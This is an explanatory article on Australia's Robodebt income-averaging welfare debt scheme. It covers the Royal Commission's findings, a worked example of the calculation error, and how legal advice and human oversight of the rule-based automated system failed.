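# What the Robodebt Royal Commission teaches about human oversight of automated government decisions

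## What Robodebt was and what the Royal Commission examined

Between 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a programme popularly known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, based on a calculation that the law did not allow. An automated system took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, usually as one figure for a year or a period of work, spread it evenly across the fortnights of that period, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight. If those figures implied that the person had received too much benefit, the government raised a debt. The method, called income averaging, produces wrong figures for anyone whose pay varied between fortnights, as most recipients' pay did.

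The government abandoned the practice after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not by themselves prove a debt. In August 2022, after a change of government, it set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The sole commissioner, Catherine Holmes, delivered the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) the following July. Holmes had expected to explain how such an unreliable method came to drive government debt collection. She wrote in the preface that she was startled by the number of other ways the Scheme failed the public interest, including the ineffectiveness of the institutions that should have checked it. People who design human oversight of automated decisions study the Scheme because it ran for more than four years even though the government had lawyers, Cabinet procedures, an appeals tribunal and an ombudsman.

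### Who did what

Two departments shared responsibility for welfare payments. The Department of Social Services (DSS) handled policy and legislation. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which later became Services Australia, paid the benefits under the name Centrelink and pursued overpayments. DHS staff conceived, designed and ran the Scheme, but most of the expertise on whether it was lawful was in DSS. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records a reluctance within DHS to share information about the proposal.

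The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied the income figures, which officials called PAYG data because employers report wages to the ATO under the pay-as-you-go tax system.

Each department answered to its own minister. When DHS proposed the idea in February 2015, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, was Minister for Social Services and Senator Marise Payne was Minister for Human Services. Morrison was the senior minister in the portfolio, and DHS needed his authority to develop the proposal. Alan Tudge took over Human Services in February 2016 and held the post when the online system started and the public criticism began.

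Cabinet approved the Scheme through its Expenditure Review Committee, which settles spending and savings for the annual budget. The committee judged the Scheme from a New Policy Proposal (NPP), the standard document for a budget measure. The Scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio that year, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

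Outside the departments, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate how DHS ran the programme, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) could hear an individual's appeal against a debt.

### From data match to debt collector

DHS first sent the ATO the identity details of people who had received benefits. The ATO returned income data only where it could match a person with high confidence, as a Senate committee explained in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. A computer then compared the income employers had reported with the income the person had declared to DHS at the time.

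If the two differed, DHS sent the recipient a letter. Once the online version was running, the letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct the employer's figure on a website. DHS staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter so that people would have to respond online.

A recipient who could explain the difference, for instance with payslips, might hear no more about it. Otherwise the system averaged their income, even if they had never received the letter or could not find old records. It also averaged the income of recipients who logged in and confirmed the employer's figure. Many did so because the figure was a correct total for the year, and DHS did not warn them how it would use their answer.

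Averaging meant dividing the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had named, which was often the entire financial year even if the person had worked only part of it. The system applied some rules to allow for recipients' varied circumstances, but this division was the basic step. Benefits shrink once a person's income in a fortnight passes a set level. If the averaged figure passed that level, the system treated the person as overpaid for that fortnight, and DHS raised a debt.

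By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system. These figures undercut DHS officials' later defence of averaging as a "last resort".

DHS could add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, to the debt. Charging the penalty presupposed that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, which averaging could not establish. DHS deducted money from the payments of people still on benefits and required former recipients to enter a repayment arrangement. If former recipients did not respond, DHS referred them to private debt collectors, who worked on commission. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. DHS could also take a person's tax refund.

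### How this differed from earlier practice

DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only prompted an investigation. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Only then might DHS raise a debt. The Commission identified five differences under Robodebt:

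1. DHS treated PAYG data as the primary evidence of income and raised debts on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.
2. Recipients now had to produce the evidence to disprove a debt, where compliance officers had previously gathered the evidence to establish one.
3. DHS had used averaging in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, and now applied it automatically whenever it had not received and accepted other information.
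4. DHS planned to conduct most cases entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible, because the predicted savings depended on it.
5. DHS went back over several past years, about five at the start, where it had earlier run its reviews annually.

The burden on recipients was heavy. DHS's own website, at least at the start, had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and others were unhelpful.

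Only the move online is automation in the ordinary sense. The other changes concern what counts as proof, who has to supply it and how far back the government may reach. Officials could have made all of these changes without a computer, and largely did. The first full version of the Scheme, from July 2015, used staff instead of the online platform and also raised debts from PAYG data when people did not respond.

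### Chronology

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2014 | Compliance staff in DHS write a minute proposing to assess entitlement from averaged PAYG data. |
| Late 2014 | DHS takes the concept to DSS, whose lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the legislation. |
| 12 February 2015 | DHS submits the proposal to ministers in a briefing called an Executive Minute. |
| 20 February 2015 | Morrison authorises DHS to develop it further with DSS. |
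| 25 March 2015 | Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approves the measure. |
| May 2015 | The government adopts it in the 2015–16 Budget, and DHS begins a pilot that covers 2,600 recipients by the end of June. |
| 1 July 2015 | DHS starts the manual version. |
| 11 July 2016 | DHS puts the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) into limited release. |
| September 2016 | DHS releases the OCI in full and begins sending 20,000 letters a week. |
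| December 2016 – January 2017 | Newspapers, social media users and welfare groups publicise demonstrably wrong debts. |
| February 2017 | DHS renames the programme Employment Income Confirmation; Tudge's changes in this period include a manual step before averaging. |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reports on the OCI and does not question its legal authority. |
| October 2018 | DHS starts reviews on a new platform, Check and Update Past Income. |
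| February and June 2019 | Two recipients, Ms Masterton and then Deanna Amato, challenge their debts in the Federal Court. |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged PAYG data alone cannot establish a debt. |
| 19 November 2019 | The government announces that it will stop raising debts solely from averaged data; recipients begin a class action the same day. |
| May – June 2020 | After advice that it would lose part of the class action, the government announces refunds and cancellations, and it closes the Scheme on 30 June. |
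| November 2020 | The government settles the class action on the day set for trial. |

Sources give different starting dates for Robodebt, mostly because the programme had so many names. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the pilot to early 2015. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* starts from the manual version in July 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission dates the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) to 2015, apparently counting the pilot and the manual version. The Royal Commission and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* date the launch of the OCI itself to July 2016.

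### The scale

DHS planned to review 866,857 cases from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 in which two sets of records did not match. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most promising files for each of those years, and the Commission thought those reviews had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. The government nevertheless extended the measure to later years, eventually as far as 2017–18.

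DHS's workload jumped from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by the end of September 2016, roughly a fiftyfold increase.

Ministers expected the budget package Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments to save $1.7 billion over five years (all amounts are in Australian dollars), mostly through the measure that became Robodebt. The forecasts rose as the programme grew. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of Chapter 14 of the Commission's report, budgeted savings from 2014–15 to 2021–22 were $4.772 billion, but estimated actual savings were about $406 million. Running the Scheme and winding it back cost an estimated $971 million, which left the government about $565 million worse off than if it had done nothing.

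The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Those totals cover debts that DHS had based wholly or partly on averaging. Some recipients had been overpaid, but DHS never established the correct amounts, so the totals do not measure how much of the money people actually owed.

### The Commission's powers and evidence

The Governor-General, who represents the monarch in Australia, appoints a royal commission to inquire into a stated matter and report on it. It cannot convict or punish anyone. Its main power is to gather evidence, under rules set out in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (2026), the current compilation of the law. A commissioner may summon witnesses, question them on oath, and demand documents or written statements by notice. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse risks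 two years in prison. The power to demand documents extends to confidential legal advice, although legal privilege may still be a reasonable excuse for withholding it. The Robodebt inquiry needed access to such advice to examine why lawyers' warnings had not been acted on.

The government directed Holmes to examine who set up the Scheme, how and why they did so, how officials and ministers handled the concerns and legal challenges it provoked, the use of private debt collectors, and the Scheme's human and economic effects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents in response. The Commission heard evidence from 115 witnesses during 303 hours of hearings and received 1,099 submissions from the public and organisations.

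The Royal Commission's published report runs to more than 990 pages and makes 57 recommendations. The government's response puts the number at 56, apparently because one recommendation, on the secrecy of Cabinet documents, is unnumbered in the Commission's list. In a separate sealed chapter, the Commission referred a number of people to other bodies for further investigation.

This evidence is solid on how the Scheme worked, because DHS's own files and figures describe it. Findings about what particular officials knew or intended need more care. The Commission acknowledged that direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, so it reconstructed events from emails, briefs and drafts, which it quoted at length. Many of its conclusions about motive are inferences from those papers, and several of the officials disputed them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people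 whom Holmes had referred to it. In March 2026 it found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and no corrupt conduct by the other four, though it applied a statutory definition of corruption and looked only at specific events.

### Fixed rules, and the terms for overseeing them

Robodebt involved no machine learning. The Commission described the automation as a set of business rules, meaning instructions that staff wrote in advance and the computer applied to every case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission calling the system "extremely rigid", since the rules would stay the same until a person changed them. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) reports an interview in which Anton van den Hengel, who directed the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, argued that the failures came from ordinary human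 decisions, which automation had only applied at scale.

He is right about the technology, but "only" understates the effect of scale. The Commission concluded that automation was a key factor in the harm because it removed people from the process at the outset. The simplicity of the rules also makes the failure of oversight harder to excuse. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that the harms of such a simple algorithm were entirely predictable. People without technical skill could see that dividing a casual worker's yearly pay by 26 would misstate what they earned in a given fortnight.

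Robodebt was a simple form of automated decision-making, a term that covers any use of a computer system to make, recommend or shape all or part of an official decision. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee cites Ombudsman guidance that applies the term to everything from a program that calculates a payment by a statutory formula to a machine-learning tool that makes predictions.

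Human review is when a person examines an individual case, before or after the decision. For example, a compliance officer might check a file, or a tribunal member might hear an appeal against a debt. Human oversight includes case review and all the other ways people can detect, correct or stop a system's errors, such as legal advice, audit and ministerial control. The difference matters because a reviewer can apply the prescribed rule correctly and still produce an unlawful debt if the rule itself is unlawful, so someone must also be responsible for questioning the rule.

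## Checking that the calculation matches the law

The most basic check on an automated decision is to compare the calculation with the law. Someone writes down the calculation the statute requires and the one the system performs, then looks for people whose results would differ between the two. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check this way by hand.

### The statutory test and the system's version of it

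The Social Security Act 1991 set a person's benefit one fortnight at a time, using the income they actually earned or received in that fortnight. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that benefits exist to support people when they need it, so someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight should get help then.

The real rates depended on the type of payment and the person's circumstances. A simplified income test needs only three numbers: the full benefit (B), the income a person can earn before the benefit starts to shrink (F), and the share of each further dollar that comes off the benefit (t). For someone who earns y in a fortnight:

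> entitlement(y) = B − t × (y − F)

A person who earns less than F gets the full benefit, and the entitlement never falls below zero. The true debt is then the total, over all the fortnights on benefit in which the person received too much, of:

> amount paid − entitlement(income actually earned in that fortnight)

Robodebt replaced the income figure and left the rest alone:

> amount paid − entitlement(employer's total ÷ number of fortnights in the employer's period)

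The two formulas are certain to agree only if the person earned exactly the average in every fortnight on benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, summarising the Royal Commission's conclusions, says the system did not sufficiently allow for people who earned nothing, or less than one twenty-sixth of their annual income, in a fortnight when they received benefits.

DHS staff believed that the law permitted the substitution. Their June 2014 minute cited section 1068-G8 of the Act, which authorises a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, the Commission considered that the minute was based on a complete misunderstanding of the provision. Two of the officers behind the proposal, neither a lawyer, later said they had seen no conflict with the Act because averaging also produced an amount for each fortnight. But the Act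 required the income for each particular fortnight, and averaging gives only a notional amount.

### A worked example

Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of fortnightly income does not reduce the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year the person has no income, tells DHS so, and receives the full $500 benefit each fortnight. The employer reports $26,000 for the financial year without saying when the job ended, so the system divides the total by 26.

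| | Actual income | Averaged income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Amount paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | nil | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | nil | $5,850 |
| 10 per cent penalty | nil | $585 |

The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but faces a bill for $6,435.

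Averaging does work for a steady earner. Take someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, receives benefits all year and declares only $600 each time. DHS pays this person $250 a fortnight when the correct amount is $50, an overpayment of $5,200 over the year. The employer again reports $26,000, the average is again $1,000, and the system correctly calculates the overpayment as $5,200.

The employer's figure is the same for both people, so it cannot show which of them owes money. For the first person, a total of $26,000 is consistent with any debt from nil to $6,500. The debt is nil if the person earned all the income while off benefit. It is $6,500 if the person earned at least $1,100 in every fortnight on benefit, enough to reduce the entitlement to zero. Averaging produces one number in that range, which is then treated as the debt.

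Averaging can also miss real debts. Suppose someone on benefit all year earns $200 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, and declares none of it. They have been overpaid $650, but their average income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the free amount, so the system finds no debt. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office, says DHS's guidelines for compliance officers had acknowledged that averaging could err in either direction when earnings fluctuated.

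An honest claimant's debt could depend on whether their employer had reported the dates of the job. If the employer in the first example had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the system would have spread the $26,000 over those fortnights alone and found no debt. But employers did not have to report dates. The ATO told a Senate inquiry that 49.1 per cent of the income records it sent DHS in 2016 were for a full year of employment, and the other 50.9 per cent included part-year information. A full-year record might describe someone who had worked all year or someone whose employer had not given dates.

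Correct dates would not have fixed the calculation for people with irregular shifts, because their pay varied within the period. The Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that averaged data could support a debt only if further evidence showed that the recipient earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods that precisely matched those the employer had declared.

### Silence as evidence of a debt

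The system had to average because DHS had stopped collecting the figures that the statutory formula required. DHS could still demand fortnightly payroll records from employers but, according to Meers and colleagues, chose instead to accept averaged tax data as the best evidence already available. The system's scale depended on that choice, which DHS guidelines had previously allowed only after staff had tried every other means.

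DHS put the burden of proof on recipients by treating both silence and a confirmed annual total as grounds for a debt, though neither shows what the person earned in a particular fortnight. The honest claimant in the example above could truthfully confirm $26,000 and still be given a debt.

The recipient also had no clear legal duty to reply. DHS's letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but they were not formal notices under the law that lets the department demand information. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the legal basis for the request.

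Asking people to enter their own data can be reasonable. Meers and colleagues compare the OCI with two services that already relied on this, online tax returns and DHS's own fortnightly income reporting. Both cover a recent period, and their users are generally current or recent customers who know they may need to keep records. Through the OCI, DHS asked people about income from up to six financial years earlier, and many of them had left the benefit system.

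The same paper concludes that OCI debts were accurate on the information DHS had when it made the decision, but adds that the system would calculate an accurate debt only if the customer was "ready, willing and able" to supply the right data. The first statement sets a low standard, since any calculation that adds up its inputs correctly would meet it. In the Amato case in 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed at all.

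In 2009–10, before DHS stopped making inquiries, staff checked discrepancies by hand. The Senate committee reported that in about 25.5 per cent of them, the recipient or employer showed that the payment had been correct. Those were the files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, so the share of people who owed nothing was probably higher among all the mismatches that Robodebt pursued.

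### What DHS's own figures showed

In 2014, before the proposal reached ministers, DHS did the essential check by comparing debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually. The two amounts differed in just over 95 per cent of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary. That figure counts differences of any size, so it does not show how large the errors were or how many people owed nothing. It was still strong evidence against using averages as proof, but work on the proposal sped up.

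The pilot in May and June 2015 provided a second warning. About 60 per cent of the 2,600 recipients did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget costings had assumed. The Commission called the result alarming, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It meant that, at full scale, 60 per cent of reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate, or about 520,000 of the 866,857 reviews then planned.

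DHS did not properly evaluate the pilot or the manual programme before it released the online system in full. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot results for the department's secretary, but according to an email from November 2015, the general manager had decided not to send it.

The online system did worse than the pilot had suggested. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people subject to it had debts calculated by averaging. The share was probably higher than the pilot had suggested because the system also averaged the income of people who responded but confirmed the annual total.

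Public argument at the time centred on how many letters led to a debt. DHS announced that about 80 per cent of those it sent between July and December 2016 had done so. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate, which DHS denied. An inquiry that finds no debt is not necessarily an error. The more serious question was how many of the debts in the 80 per cent were wrong. To find out, DHS would have had to take a sample of those debts, obtain the payslips and recalculate.

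### Tests that came late

No one tested the OCI's screens with users before the launch. DHS had scheduled that work for 2017. Recipients had trouble uploading information, and DHS's compliance officers struggled with the system too.

The department had also consulted few of the people who might have spotted the problems. The Senate committee heard that the design had not involved the ATO, the Australian Council of Social Service or the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government on online services. One compliance worker told the public sector union that their team could have pointed out many of the problems if anyone had asked. DHS consulted the Digital Transformation Agency in January 2017, but gave it four days for the work instead of four weeks. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that the agency warned against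 presenting its involvement as an endorsement.

Some of the faults were ordinary software errors. The system sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared. If it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. A Centrelink whistleblower said the system also included types of income that the assessment should have left out and miscalculated how much DHS had paid people. User testing and consultation might have caught many of these errors. Correcting them all would still have left the claimant in the worked example with a $6,435 bill, because in that case the software did what its designers intended.

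After the complaints began, DHS hired Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, under three short contracts signed in 2017, according to iTnews' *DHS hired Data61 three times to help fix its robo-debt program*. One contract covered a retrospective analysis of the system's design and implementation, and another covered advice on how to build and validate data-driven models, according to descriptions quoted in a freedom of information request, Right to Know's *Documents from Data61 2017 Contract 1*.

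From February 2017, Data61 also worked on a study of the accuracy of the ATO data, including error rates. Macdonald notes that the Commission considered the report of limited use because the data Data61 received contained an inadvertent error. Even with perfect data, the study would not have shown whether the debts were right. In the example, the ATO's figure of $26,000 is correct, and the error arises when DHS uses that annual figure to estimate fortnightly income. A study of averaging would therefore have needed to compare averaged income with payslips.

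### Responsibility for the data

The income data passed between two agencies, and neither took responsibility for whether it suited the purpose. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, DHS sent the ATO a file each year listing everyone who had received a payment in a given year or owed the department money, along with their partners.

Tyson Fawcett, who ran data management at the ATO, agreed at the Commission's hearings that the office's role had been "passive". According to The New Daily's *ATO ‘passive’ in providing robodebt data* (2022), Fawcett said he had been essentially unaware of how DHS used the data until the media raised problems. The ATO wrote to DHS about its concerns in December 2016. In July 2017, when DHS had been raising averaged debts for two years, Fawcett asked it for an urgent assurance about how it would use the data in future bulk compliance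 work, and told it to "cease and desist" until it gave one.

The 2004 version of the agencies' written data-matching protocol said that DHS might contact the employer if a recipient could not provide enough evidence. That version remained in force while DHS ran the OCI on a different basis. In April 2017, DHS rewrote the protocol to fit the system. The new version dropped the reference to employers and, as the Senate committee pointed out, lowered the standard for a recipient's information from "complete and accurate" to "sufficient".

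Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner whom the Commission engaged to examine the data matching, found that the Scheme lacked proper governance, controls and risk management. Privacy law requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy, had raised with the Senate committee the question of whether averaging, duplicated income and undelivered letters were compatible with that duty.

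The Commission also doubted whether the ATO had lawfully disclosed the data. Tax law lets an officer share a person's information for the purpose of administering social security law. The Commission thought it strongly arguable that an officer could not be satisfied that a disclosure served that purpose without knowing what DHS would do with the information. The ATO replied that general exceptions in the legislation covered the exchange. The Commission called this a "serious question" but did not rule on it.

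### Checks before launch

The Commission's recommendations address several of these failures. None of the 57 explicitly requires an agency to compare a system's results with the statutory test before launch. The nearest are the proposals to open business rules to independent experts and to give some body the power to audit automated decisions. A designer who wants to avoid Robodebt's error should therefore do more than the recommendations ask:

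1. Write the statutory test and the system's rule side by side, and mark every input for which the system substitutes an estimate. Someone who knows the legislation should confirm the statutory version. DHS's misreading of section 1068-G8 shows why the project team should not do this alone.

2. Invent people who are likely to expose a difference, such as a worker who loses a job halfway through the year or has irregular shifts, and work out their results by hand. Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission* (2022) recommends publishing a system's rules in a form that outsiders can test as well. It argues that independent assessors could then have demonstrated the flaw in averaging from the start.

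3. Run the system on past cases that staff have already resolved with full evidence. Measure how large the errors are and how many people who owed nothing would receive a bill. Decide beforehand what result would stop the launch. DHS had its 95 per cent figure in 2014, but no rule obliged it to act on the finding, and publication alone would not have supplied one.

4. Give the system a way to report that it cannot establish a debt, and send those cases to someone with the power to obtain the missing records. The agency then keeps the burden of proof, which the same submission identifies as a requirement of administrative law.

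5. Write down the assumptions behind the forecast savings and compare them with the pilot. Recommendation 15.5 asks the two departments to document the basis and data sources for the assumptions in compliance budget measures. Recommendation 15.6 asks them to give that documentation to the Department of Finance so that it can test the costings. With a written assumption about response rates, Finance could have compared it with the 60 per cent who did not reply. Both recommendations concern costings, however, and a scheme could meet its savings forecast by collecting money that people did not owe.

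6. Test the letters and screens with the people who will receive them, including former recipients, and find out what the system does to those who never reply. Recommendation 23.3 calls for specific testing focused on recipients whenever the departments develop a new programme.

7. Trace the data from its source to the final decision, and confirm at each stage that the agency may lawfully use it and that it measures what the decision requires. Recommendation 16.1 asks the government to obtain legal advice on the whole exchange between Services Australia and the ATO, and 16.2 asks the agencies to review how they govern it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepts both. It reports that external lawyers have confirmed that the current exchanges comply with tax secrecy, social security confidentiality and privacy law. Those exchanges include Single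 Touch Payroll, through which employers report wages each time they pay staff. The advice settles whether the agencies may share the data, but they still have to check whether a given figure can prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

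## Getting legal advice and acting on it

Between late 2014 and September 2019, four groups of lawyers advised parts of the Australian government that averaged income could not, or might not, establish a welfare debt. DSS's in-house lawyers raised the problem before the Scheme began. The private firm Clayton Utz reached the same view in August 2018, followed by the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the government's central legal practice, in March 2019 and the Solicitor-General in September 2019. Only the Solicitor-General's advice led the government to stop. Meanwhile, lawyers in both departments wrote advice defending averaging, and DHS twice came close to asking an outside lawyer.

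### The DSS advice of late 2014

DHS's June 2014 minute did not list the legislation as an obstacle. Macdonald recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting forward a proposal that no policy, legal or outside experts had tested. Jason Ryman, a director, shared them but felt time pressure to go ahead.

DHS described the concept to DSS that October. According to the legal magazine LSJ, DSS then independently sought legal advice on whether the government could use annual tax data to work out fortnightly entitlements. The lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act's fortnightly income test. DSS's policy staff said more bluntly that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that a debt calculated that way might be wrong. Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Commission that the advice was "as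 definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported.

Accounts differ on whether DHS received the advice. A DSS lawyer, Lisa Keeling, said that DSS had not shared it, and the Commission found no evidence that it had. But DSS claimed in March 2017 that it had told DHS, mainly in conversation. DHS must at least have known the conclusion, because its February 2015 briefing to ministers recorded DSS's view that the measure would need new legislation. If DHS never saw the document, it lacked the reasoning behind that conclusion.

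The Cabinet proposal that followed in March said no legislation was necessary. DSS later explained that it had come to understand the process better, but it did not ask its lawyers whether that understanding made the Scheme lawful. It sought no further advice on the question until 2017.

### DHS's unfinished work of January 2017

DHS's lawyers took up the question in January 2017, when wrong debts were being widely reported in the press. An official named Jackson had requested advice, and Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, worked on a draft. On 10 January Gladman told a senior colleague, Lisa Carmody, that the arguments for averaging were "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023). He urged the department to consult AGS. The Commission found that the lawyers had drafted instructions and identified an AGS lawyer who was ready to advise.

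DHS did not go ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two later versions of Gladman's draft omitted the recommendation to seek outside advice and described the arguments for averaging as "reasonable". The Royal Commission alleged that Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS, had stopped the work to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Campbell.

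Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, returned from leave on 16 January and asked what advice DHS already had. Maris Stipnieks, who ran the branch that advised on benefit programmes, replied that it had plenty on particular aspects of the process but nothing on the whole. By then, DHS had been raising debts based on averaged income for about eighteen months.

On Saturday 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the Scheme, asked for quick legal advice after The Guardian reported on a possible class action. She doubted DHS needed formal external advice yet and wanted to "not scare the horses". Musolino replied that night that no advice covered the full process and that DHS could consider getting some. On Monday Musolino recommended a full legal review to Jonathan Hutson, the deputy secretary responsible for the lawyers. Her email listed seven questions, including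 whether averaging was lawful when DHS had no other income information and what legal sign-off DHS had obtained before launch.

Golightly decided against it. Hutson, who had the same rank, told the NACC that the matter must have fallen off the "critical path". Another DHS lawyer, Glyn Fiveash, sent Musolino a very short advice the same Monday. The NACC did not decide whether Musolino should have understood it to mean that the department's position was untenable.

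### The DSS advice of 2017

DSS asked its lawyers for advice again in early 2017, after the Ombudsman had begun an investigation. The officials who asked had recently taken over compliance policy and could not find all the earlier papers. They wanted the lawyers to confirm how the Scheme complied with the legislation.

The lawyer advised that if a person had been given the chance to supply income details and had not done so, the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" to raise and recover a debt. The lawyer cited no section of the Act and no court decision, and failed to address the problem the 2014 lawyers had identified, which remains even if the department tries other methods first.

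According to an internal DSS email from around the end of February 2017, the policy side had grown more comfortable with averaging, but this "doesn't represent a change in the legal position". By then the responsible officials had both pieces of legal advice. They could have asked an outside lawyer which was right. Instead, they wrote the Ombudsman an explanation of why the two differed, which the Commission found to be untrue.

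The Commission concluded that the 2017 advice was wrong, that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it, and that DSS had wanted advice it could use to protect itself. The officials said they had needed to clarify the law after a restructure. New staff with incomplete files have good reason to ask for advice. But a lawyer asked to confirm that a running programme is lawful is more likely to say yes than one asked an open question, especially when ministers are defending the programme in public.

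DSS sent its explanation to DHS's lawyers on 1 March. Musolino told the NACC that she understood from it that DSS considered the Scheme lawful. The Ombudsman's April report, which included a letter from the DSS secretary saying the same, gave her further confidence. Both assurances depended heavily on DSS's position, although they looked separate, and the only legal support for that position was an advice that cited no law.

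### How DHS answered later doubts

In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, devoted the main lecture at a national administrative law conference to the problem. DHS had nine officers registered, including three of its general counsel, and had told staff not to comment on the Scheme. In emails during the lecture, Stipnieks told Musolino that Hanks was arguing that averaging was inconsistent with social security law and that someone should test it in the Federal Court. Musolino summarised the lecture for Campbell that evening, adding that none of the criticisms was new, and Campbell wrote "Noted" on a printed copy.

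Musolino did not ask anyone to examine Hanks's argument. She relied on Stipnieks and his colleagues to raise it with her if they thought it had merit. Stipnieks could not recall forming a considered view of the argument.

Renee Leon, who replaced Campbell at DHS in October 2017, asked more directly. In early 2018, after the tribunal had rejected an averaged debt, she wrote "Did we make an error?" on a brief. Musolino replied that averaging was "defensible and reasonable", though vulnerable on review. Stipnieks's branch had drafted the reply. In April the law professor Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. Leon asked for advice again, then asked Musolino at a meeting whether the department was confident. Musolino said it was, because of a longstanding principle that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence.

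No such principle exists, but the NACC identified a similar, real rule that an official ordinarily has no duty to look for evidence and may decide on the material at hand. That rule can justify refusing a benefit to an applicant who has not shown that they qualify. To take money back, however, the official needs material that rationally shows the person was not entitled to it, and a missing payslip does not show that.

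### The Clayton Utz draft of August 2018

In mid-2018 DHS referred a tribunal decision to DSS. The decision, which drew on Carney's article, had found that averaging was unlawful. DSS asked Clayton Utz whether it could lawfully use averaging to determine income. In August DSS received the firm's draft advice that it could not.

DSS did not have the draft finalised or act on it. The Commission wrote in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, that the draft should have led DSS to suspend averaging at once, or at least to consult the Solicitor-General immediately. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged data for another fifteen months.

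Leaving legal advice in draft helps an official who does not want the answer, because the department can know what its lawyers think and still say it has no final advice. According to Lawyers Weekly, Holmes called it an "alarming feature" that the departments' lawyers left advice in draft and did not make sure senior officials saw it. Paul Menzies-McVey, a former DSS chief counsel, admitted at the hearings that there had been concern about the Scheme's legality while it was running, according to The New Daily's *Top lawyer admits ‘uncertainty’ of robodebt legality* (2023).

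Campbell became secretary of DSS in September 2017. The Canberra news site Riotact reported that government lawyers held on for months to advice that the Scheme was unlawful because they were afraid to take it to her. Anna Fredericks, a former principal legal officer, said there was talk in 2018 that "no one wanted to give her bad news". This is evidence of Campbell's reputation among staff, but it does not by itself show why this draft went no further.

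### The advice of 2019

The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS) became involved when Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In March 2019 its lawyers advised the Department of Human Services (DHS) that, because her pay had varied, averaging could neither measure her income accurately nor establish a debt, and that no provision allowed DHS to treat the average as if it could. DHS could defend averaging in court and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt to nil from other evidence and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate. At AGS's suggestion, it also began seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion on whether averaged data could prove a debt.

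On 24 September 2019, about six months after the AGS advice, the Solicitor-General advised that the government could not use averaged income to establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government settled Deanna Amato's case on that basis and announced the end of the practice eight weeks after receiving the advice.

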